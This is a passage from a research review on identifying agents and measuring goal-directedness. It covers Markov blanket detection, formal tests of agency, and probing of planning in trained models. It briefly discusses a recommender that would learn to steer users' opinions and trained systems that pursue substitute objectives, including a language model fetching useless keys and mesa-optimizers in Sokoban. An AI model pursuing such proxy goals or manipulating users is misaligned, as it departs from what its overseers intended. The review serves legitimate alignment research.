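Friston uses Markov blankets more ambitiously. His free energy principle holds that if a system persists and a Markov blanket separates it from its environment, we can describe its interior as making approximate inferences about what lies outside. Critch's diagram of a living system is nearly identical to one in a 2022 textbook that Friston co-wrote. But Critch rejects the assumption that organisms minimize free energy, partly because many of them seem to settle for what is good enough.

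*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, argues that this literature confuses a property of statistical models with a physical border. Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as the statistical property. A node's blanket consists of the nodes that directly influence it, the nodes it directly influences, and any other nodes that directly influence the latter. Someone who knows the values of these nodes can ignore the rest of the network when making inferences about the first one, which saves a lot of calculation. The paper calls this a Pearl blanket. What it calls a Friston blanket is supposed to be a physical border, such as a cell membrane, and the usefulness of Pearl blankets is not evidence that Friston blankets exist.

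Their main example is a 2013 simulation in which Friston let particles interact in a "primordial soup". He recorded which particles affected each other electrochemically, picked out the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and then identified the blanket around them. In a picture of the soup, the blanket particles form a ring that looks like a membrane.

Bruineberg and colleagues raise two objections. First, Friston counted electrochemical influences but ignored the Newtonian forces in the same simulation, without giving a reason. Second, the ring is unsurprising because the forces work only at short range, so any cluster's immediate influences will be nearby. More generally, the blanket depends on which states we choose as internal, so we can't use it to determine what is inside and what is outside.

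This is a strong objection to reading borders directly off a diagram. Blankets might still be useful for finding agents if a further rule could pick out the right internal states, but the result would then depend largely on that rule.

### Algorithms that detect blankets

Statisticians have methods for finding the blanket of a variable they have chosen. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (2026) presents a new one and reports good results on synthetic and real genetic data. Finding agents is harder because the algorithm must first work out which variables belong inside the agent.

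Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that blankets are far too common to identify objects. Every microscopic element has one at every moment, and allowing blankets to move creates many more. They therefore add a preference for simplicity, choosing the blankets that give the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

Their algorithm labels each observed element as object, boundary or environment, and the labels can change over time. Each group has a few hidden variables that summarize its behavior. The object's and environment's hidden variables can affect each other only through the boundary's, and an element can't go from object to environment without first being part of the boundary. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and kept the result that scored best on a measure of both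 accuracy and simplicity.

They tested it on four simulations:

- **Newton's cradle.** An earlier method with fixed blankets always chose the middle ball as the object. The new one most often labeled the swinging balls as the object and the resting balls as the environment, with balls briefly becoming the boundary when they collided. In another common solution, the resting balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other.
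- **A burning fuse.** The algorithm labeled the flame as the object and followed it along the fuse, with a boundary at the front and back of the burning zone. Some runs chose the burned part of the fuse instead, but these scored lower.
- **The Lorenz attractor.** This is a single point that moves chaotically between two loops. The algorithm labeled the point as object near one loop, environment near the other and boundary in between.
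- **A simulated cell.** Particles gathered into something like a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and the algorithm used five, including separate ones for the early and late forms of the membrane.

The flame is the most impressive result, because critics had used flames as an example of something that can't have a Markov blanket. The Lorenz result is harder to interpret as finding an object, since there is only one thing moving and the labels describe phases of its motion. There is also no correct answer to compare the results with, so people can only judge whether they look sensible. Beck and Ramstead also warn that this version is unreliable for prediction, because it approximates the dynamics with linear equations and lets the labels change independently of what the object is doing.

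In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke tried to find agents more directly, using data from simulated agents, each a simple state machine, in a shared environment. The program groups variables that have high mutual information and tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing for a small leak. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. It then sorts the variables in each group into sensory, active and internal ones.

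The program merged agents that interacted or shared resources, and it tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. It would also count several solar panels in different places as one agent, because they all respond to sunlight in the same way. Zarncke came to accept this result. The panels are like the two copies of Emmy, except that the panels don't choose anything, and the statistics alone can't distinguish the two cases. Zarncke says the method can't yet discover agents in real-world data.

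Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, modified Beck and Ramstead's algorithm so that the user states what an object has to do and the algorithm penalizes any blanket that doesn't meet those requirements. Possati demonstrated this on a simulated cup, with nodes for the wall, the interior and the hand or air outside. A gradual change in the requirements could suddenly change the kind of boundary the algorithm chose, and when the data were weak, the requirements largely determined the answer. This follows almost directly from how Possati scores the blankets. Letting the requirements shape the boundary is useful to a designer, but someone looking for unknown agents would want a boundary that doesn't depend on what they are looking for.

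### A test on self-replicating spots

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) tests whether lifelike objects have the Markov blankets that Friston's theory requires. The Gray–Scott model simulates two chemicals that react and diffuse. Under the right conditions they form spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die.

Pearson compared the average concentration of the other chemical in a spot's core with its average in a ring just outside the spot. The proposed blanket was the net flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge. If the blanket worked, then once we knew the flow, learning the core's average would give us no further information about the ring's.

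Over about 96,000 observations of spots, the core and the ring shared roughly 0.11 bits of information. Once the flow, the proposed blanket, was known, they shared 0.19 bits, so the blanket made the dependence stronger. According to Pearson, this happens because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. If we know the difference between two numbers, we can work out one from the other, even if the numbers were unrelated to begin with. When Pearson used the concentrations at the edge as the blanket instead, the figure fell to 0.09 bits, still far from zero.

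A thicker blanket worked. Pearson added a band of the surrounding chemicals to the blanket and measured the dependence between the core and whatever lay beyond the band. The radius of a typical spot was about 21 pixels. As a control, Pearson repeated the test on disks of the same size in the empty areas between spots:

| Width of the band | Spots | Empty disks |
|---|---|---|
| None (flow only) | 0.25 bits | 0.31 bits |
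| 8 pixels | 0.13 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 16 pixels | 0.05 bits | About 0 |
| 24 pixels | About 0 | About 0 |

These results don't refute every claim about blankets. Pearson tested averages at a single moment, while Beck and Ramstead define a blanket by the boundary's whole path through time and say that it will not generally appear in snapshots. Critch's infiltration differs from both because it concerns what the present environment adds to a prediction of the next step.

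The control is a problem for finding organisms by looking for barriers to information. Any patch of the chemical field has a blanket if we make the band thick enough, and the empty patches need a thinner band than the spots do. A search for blankets would therefore find empty patches at least as easily as spots. To tell them apart, we would need to look at something else, such as the spots' ability to maintain themselves and reproduce.

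## Definitions of a goal-directed system

Empty patches of a simulation can have Markov blankets, so identifying agents requires a further property. An obvious candidate is having a goal. The 2018 text leaves an observer to judge whether a system has a goal. Researchers have since proposed definitions that replace this judgment with a calculation or an experiment.

### Why every system maximizes something

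Every system meets the simplest definition of having a goal, which is that it maximizes some utility function. Learning that a system meets this definition therefore gives us no information about it. For any system, we can write a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. A rock on a hillside, for example, maximizes a function that assigns 1 to staying still. We can also assign 0 to every outcome. All actions then tie for best, so even a machine that flips coins maximizes the function. Abel and colleagues trace this result to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a system's goals from its behavior.

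Ruling out ties by requiring the actual behavior to be the only best one barely helps, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. In their framework, an observer attributes to a system both a goal and beliefs about its surroundings. If the system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds to the same history in the same way, the observer can attribute to it the belief that any departure from its actual behavior will permanently destroy its chance of success. Given that belief, its actual behavior is the only best one, whatever that behavior is.

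Random systems fail the stricter test because when a mixture of behaviors is best, each behavior in the mixture is just as good. This can change for systems with limited memory, which sometimes do best by randomizing. The test therefore separates deterministic systems from random ones rather than systems with goals from systems without them, and the rock still passes.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested asking whether it is useful to describe a system as having goals. In his terms, we take the intentional stance when we predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the physical stance when we predict it from the laws of physics and the system's physical makeup.

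*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses some of Dennett's examples to illustrate the difference between describing a system by its goals and by its mechanism. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. For a neural network that plays go, a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

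### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a probability. Their method starts from a record of what a system receives and does at each step, so someone must first decide where the system ends. They consider two kinds of explanation for this record. A device explanation is a rule that gives the odds of each output based on the inputs and outputs so far. An agent explanation consists of a utility function, a model of the environment, and the assumption that the system usually takes the best available action.

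Every explanation assigns some probability to the record. Averaging over all the devices, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, gives a number M<sub>d</sub>. Averaging over all the agents in the same way gives M<sub>g</sub>. If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which allows about 10<sup>14</sup> deterministic rules. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. The odds below follow from their reported figures.

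| What the triangle did | Favored explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route is better evidence of a goal than the direct one. A simple reaction rule explains the direct route fairly well, whereas the clumsy route led to the blue balloon, which was hard enough to reach that it more than made up for the detours. A weakness of the method is that it considers only two explanations, so it reports a 92% probability of a device for random movement, which neither explanation fits.

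The result can also depend heavily on which agents we consider. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. If agents can't change goals, the odds favor the device explanation by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the odds favored the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one. Similarly, they classed a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals on their list.

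Considering every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight, as AIXI does, would not remove the need for such choices. One of those programs is a general simulator of agents, which counts as a device, so an agent explanation can never beat the best device explanation by more than the fixed penalty for the simulator's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run. This creates the opposite problem, because the penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. To correct this, they suggest, for example, doubling the penalty for complicated utility functions, but the theory gives no reason to double it rather than change it by some other amount.

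We should expect this difficulty, given the theorem about deterministic systems. If every such system's behavior is optimal for some goal, we can't use behavior to tell agents from devices until we decide how much to penalize each explanation. Orseau and colleagues accept this. They call their probability subjective and say that every physical system can be described as an agent or as a device.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behavior is already so short that no goal can compress it. The method also looks only at what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accident for a purpose, as with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is a weak example because "stay put" is about as short as a device explanation can be. The objection is more serious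 for a complicated rule that happens to produce good results.

### Changing the world and watching the policy

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A company would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

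The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The variable D is the mouse's choice to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position, X, matches its choice 75% of the time, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The variable U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Now suppose we change one of the rules:

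| Slips | Cheese on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 25% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |

In the last row, the mouse does best by choosing left, because it will then probably slip to the right. A mouse that makes this switch is responding to the results of its choice, not just repeating a movement.

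Kenton and colleagues describe such changes by giving every ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which sets how that ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. A change to a mechanism applies in every trial, so the mouse has a chance to learn about it. Pushing the mouse to the left in a single trial changes X but not its mechanism, and the mouse can't adapt to the push in advance.

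The discovery algorithm takes a list of variables and the results of experiments on them, and then works as follows:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold everything else fixed and change one of the pair. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it. Here the ice and the cheese's usual location both get arrows to the mouse's policy.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the response survives when the first mechanism's ordinary variable no longer affects anything further on. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops caring about the ice. It still cares about the cheese, which it values for its own sake.
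3. Check that the response disappears when the responding variable no longer affects anything. A mouse whose choices make no difference has no reason to change its policy.
4. Wherever an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start a utility and the variable at its end a decision. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The algorithm correctly labels D the decision and U the utility. Kenton and colleagues proved that it always recovers the right diagram under five assumptions. These include that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its causes. The basic procedure can also require many checks. With 20 two-valued variables, it may have to check a single pair under all 262,144 settings of the other 18.

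The definition can still correct mistakes about real systems. An earlier proposal was to train a content recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers often build such models from past clicks. If people started to react differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to how it can influence people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

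### What counts as changing a policy?

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it wouldn't change its behavior if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer changes.

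This is a problem for anyone worried about what a trained system will do. Suppose training always puts the cheese on the left. One network learns to go left, and another learns to go wherever it sees cheese. Both policies are frozen after training, so neither network is an agent under the definition, yet only the second will find the cheese if we move it. Saying that the second network adapts would mean treating its reaction to what it sees as a change of policy. It is similarly unclear whether a language model changes its policy when it reads about a new rule and adjusts within a conversation while its weights stay fixed.

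zac_kenton (2022), in a post also titled *Discovering Agents*, summarized the paper for the Alignment Forum, where Ryan Carey, another researcher, raised a related objection. To apply the definition to a physical system, we have to know what counts as a policy and what counts as the system's representation of its influence on the world. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy.

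Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He wanted to develop an idea of "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved. He thought humans would qualify and ants probably wouldn't quite. This distinction seems necessary, because otherwise almost anything shaped by evolution or a designer would inherit some agency.

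Everitt also pointed to a partial answer in the paper's appendix, which uses repetition to find the mechanisms. Suppose a program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines. Its policy in the second round depends on the reward it got in the first, and that reward depends on the machines' payout rule. If we merge the two rounds and leave out the individual rewards, we get an arrow from the payout rule to the policy. This method doesn't work for a system that faces a situation only once.

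The merging also hides how the agent learns. The definition compares the agent's policies before and after a change, and assumes that the later policy is already the best response. It doesn't describe how long the agent takes to find that response, or what the agent does if it learns slowly or badly.

### Three modelers and a thermometer

The labels also depend on which variables the modeler includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. If a modeler includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeler leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeler leaves out the readings instead. None of these labelings is absurd, since we can say that someone chose a blueprint to get a thermometer or chose a thermometer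 to get correct readings.

The number of agents the algorithm finds can depend on which variables are included. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions using reward predictions from a "critic". The algorithm finds two agents when all the variables are included, but only one when some are left out. It also wrongly merges a human and a robot that share a utility function into one agent, though this case violates one of its assumptions.

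The modeller must also choose whether to include separate mechanism variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that we can draw essentially the same mouse example either way, but the algorithm finds an agent only when these variables are included.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's behavior if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Calculating it requires the system's policy, a utility function, and a way to find out what other policies would achieve in the same environment.

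A system can pursue a goal without being perfect at it, so the method considers every level of success that is possible. For each level, it takes the most random policy that achieves that level on average, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. It then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the real one. The score is

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ ( log π′(action) − log(1/n) ) ].

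π is the system's real policy, and π′ ranges over the "most random" policies for the utility function U. The sum runs over all the system's decisions. π′(action) is the probability that π′ gives to the action the system takes, given what it can observe, and n is the number of actions available. E<sub>π</sub> is the average when the system follows π. Subtracting log(1/n) compares the prediction with a uniform guess.

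Take a single decision between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. The most random policies all choose the better action with probability e<sup>β</sup>/(e<sup>β</sup> + 1), where β measures how strongly the policy favors it. If a system chooses the better action 90% of the time, the best prediction has β = 2.2, which also gives 90%. Using base-2 logarithms, so that the result is in bits, the score is

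0.9 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53.

| How often the system chooses the better action | β | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.53 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 0.53 |

In the last row, a system that reliably avoids the better action gets the same score as one that reliably takes it, because both are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make such scores negative.

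Doubling both utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. The score is zero if the system can't affect the outcome. Scores add up across decisions, so longer tasks allow higher scores.

If we don't know the goal, we can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. This becomes trivial again if the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, because then any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goals over other variables, such as where a system ends up, and warn that scoring a language model against its own text wouldn't tell us much.

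In a test of the measure, an agent had to reach a corner of a small grid without falling off a cliff. An agent with the best possible policy scored 37.8 nats for its real goal (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Enlarging the target from one square to three lowered the score to 16.8, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. A search over possible goals, without assuming the real one, still gave 33.6 for the larger target, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so seemed to have a narrower goal.

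The search can miss the highest-scoring utility function. With one target square, it found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the real goal. The measure can also be very sensitive to mistakes. An agent that made random moves 10% of the time scored 2.4 for its real goal, though the search found another utility function that scored 26.1. A likely reason is that the formula assumes an agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more utility, while this agent was as likely to make large mistakes as small ones.

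### Where the definitions disagree

The three definitions can give different answers about the same system. The last column applies MacDermott and colleagues' formula to cases they don't discuss.

| System | Agent or device? | Would it change its policy? | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | Borderline | No, unless we include its designers | High, if room temperature is the target |
| Trained go network | Agent | No, unless we include its training | High, if winning is the target |
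| Rock that blocks a pipe | Probably a device | No | Zero if the rock has only one option, high if we treat its size as a choice |

Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. One is whether a new thermostat would be different if heaters worked differently, which concerns where its behavior came from. Another is whether we can predict what an existing thermostat will do by assuming it wants a warm room. Someone deciding whether to trust a finished system mostly needs to answer the second question, but also needs to know whether the answer will hold when conditions change.

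Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures behavior only in the situations a system meets, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. A low score can also mean that we left the real goal out of our list of variables. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness.

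### Does a goal exist apart from the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". In one example, the mouse's grid contains no cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves just like one that is wandering around. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. MEG is zero in both cases. This is a problem if MEG is meant to measure how much the mouse wants something, but it is reasonable if MEG measures the evidence for a goal, because neither situation provides any.

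A more serious objection is that behavior never settles every detail of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It would run to the cheese with any of these goals. We can tell some of them apart by offering the mouse other food, but there will always be finer distinctions that we haven't tested.

The paper also discusses two mice that watch each other. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and calculating it soon becomes impractical. This limits what we can measure in practice, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. The best opening move in chess is also impractical to calculate, yet it is the same for every observer.

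Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence, because very different sets of weights can do the same job, and studying how a network responds to inputs might work even if reading its weights doesn't. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful, but they think a score describes how well a model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

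Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general, because their frame of reference includes more than the agent's boundary. We also have to choose which causal variables to use, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. For example, the network that goes wherever it sees cheese adapts if we count any change in its actions, but not if we count only changes in the rule that links what it sees to what it does.

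The intentional stance suggests that goals could depend on our choice of description without being arbitrary, because a description that depends on a frame can still predict well or badly. Once we have chosen the grid, the balloons and the kinds of explanation, "it wants a balloon" is a poor account of a triangle running in circles, and we can't change that. Similarly, the three modelers of the thermometer use different variables, but each can be wrong about what would happen if someone changed the temperature scale.

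The reply leaves open how to compare descriptions that use different frames. McGregor and colleagues say this is the main part of Dennett's idea missing from their mathematics, which can be used to list every combination of goal and belief that fits a system but not to identify the more useful ones. They suspect the answer involves the limits on what a system can remember and compute. The observer's limits matter too. We talk about what a go program wants because we can't follow all its calculations, and an observer who could follow them would have less need to describe it that way.

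Prediction is a demanding standard only if we test it in new situations. If the cheese is always on the left, "it wants cheese" and "it goes left" predict the two networks' behavior equally well, and MEG gives both networks the same score. Moving the cheese would distinguish the networks. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG after changes like this, which would combine it with Kenton and colleagues' approach, but they leave that for future work.

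## Measuring goals and planning in trained models

A system can miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. Results alone don't show which is the cause. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities.

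### Effort compared with ability

Their measure of goal-directedness is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score).

Suppose random moves earn 20 points on some task, full use of the model's abilities would earn 80, and the model earns 65. Its goal-directedness is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.75. A weaker model that could earn at most 50 points and earns 47 gets (47 − 20)/(50 − 20), or 0.9, despite its lower score. A result above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

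Estimating the full-ability score is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks, test the model on each one separately, and simulate how it would do on the whole task if it performed each subtask as well as it did in the separate tests.

They did this in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If it measures a 9 cm block and a 10 cm block once each, the shorter one will appear taller about 23% of the time. With nine measurements of each, this falls to about 1%.

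One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model could measure by separately asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors as large as the model's to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers was the full-ability score.

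In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third task, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia would interrupt it. The last task combined all these demands.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers using only those first measurements. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved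 its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The models' ranking was similar across the four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable. The measure also differs from plain skill, since GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers from a given plan but did no better than other models when it also had to come up with the plan.

The method assumes that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large one. If a model measured each block only once in both, its carelessness would count as a lack of ability, and it could still score 1. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model might stop measuring early because its developer trained it to keep its answers short. The 2018 text raised the concern that a mesa-optimizer's objective would differ from the one its training selected for. A low score is consistent with such a competing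 goal, but it doesn't show that one exists or identify it.

Newer models have replaced all eight, but researchers still study the same gap. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) links language models' basic abilities to their results as agents, and concludes that evaluations should measure both these abilities and how reliably models use them.

### A language model in a maze

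Other researchers have looked for goals in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on math problems. For some copies, only one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each text counted toward the training score, and for others every token counted. They trained a classifier to identify from a copy's activations which way it had been trained, and the classifier still worked on copies trained on different math problems. Xu and Rivera meant the one-token copies to resemble agents that pursue rare rewards. That is only an analogy, so the classifier may have detected a difference in training method that has little to do with goals.

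In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. On 7 × 7 grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

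However, the model sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. In another test, the grid had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up that key 67% of the time.

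Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a mild case of the 2018 worry that a trained system will pursue something that usually helped in training, even where it no longer helps.

The researchers then used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. Given the activations and the coordinates of a square, the probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and a simpler linear probe only 39% of the time on 11 × 11 grids. The resulting maps usually included the true positions of the agent and the goal, but often marked neighboring squares too.

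Such a map could help us tell a mistaken belief from a missing goal. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map, and 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is suggestive, but more of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid (about 87%) than on the decoded map. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so even a map with random errors would make some mistakes look sensible. Arghal and colleagues attribute part of the difference to reducing a blurry map to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid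 did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves from its activations. After the model had reasoned in writing, their best decoder got the first move right 66% of the time, up from 42% before the reasoning. For longer plans, the activations from before the reasoning were more useful, and the decoder got the first five moves right 7% of the time. Uniform guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because moves in a grid often repeat.

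The most important test is whether changing the activations changes what the model does. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from runs where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This affected the model's choice only when they changed every layer at once, either at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the tokens they had probed had no effect. The probes therefore found information present in the network, but we don't know whether the model was using it in that form.

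### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have had more success with a smaller network. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on 8 × 8 levels with four boxes. It learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board.

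Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They looked for each of these in turn:

1. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did much better with the network's memory than with the board itself. Together, the predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.
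2. They watched these routes change. In one level, the agent started with a direct route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.
3. They changed the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and added patterns from the probes to the network's memory. One pattern marked the short route as "never", and another pointed toward the long route.

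If the network acts on these plans, it should now take the long route and still solve the level. The table compares the probes' patterns with random patterns of similar size, first for the agent's route and then for a box's route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
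| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns' success rates varied widely, but the probes' patterns did better in every case. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the network's behavior depends on the plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and they found that 59 hold planned routes. Erasing what these route channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels the network solved. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a 10.5% drop, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the route channels.

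The network starts short pieces of route at the boxes and targets, then extends them one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It turns mainly when it can't continue straight. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a piece of route and erase it. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues understood this process well enough to improve it. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

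Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. This seems right by the 2018 text's loose definition, since the network does a lot of computation to find a route that works. Its objective is harder to identify, but they point to the numbers in the route channels, which act somewhat like scores for possible moves.

These scores also differ from the reward used in training. The network lost 0.1 points for each step, so it should prefer short routes, but the scores don't reflect a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless here, but it fits the 2018 prediction that a mesa-optimizer will adopt an easier substitute for the base objective.

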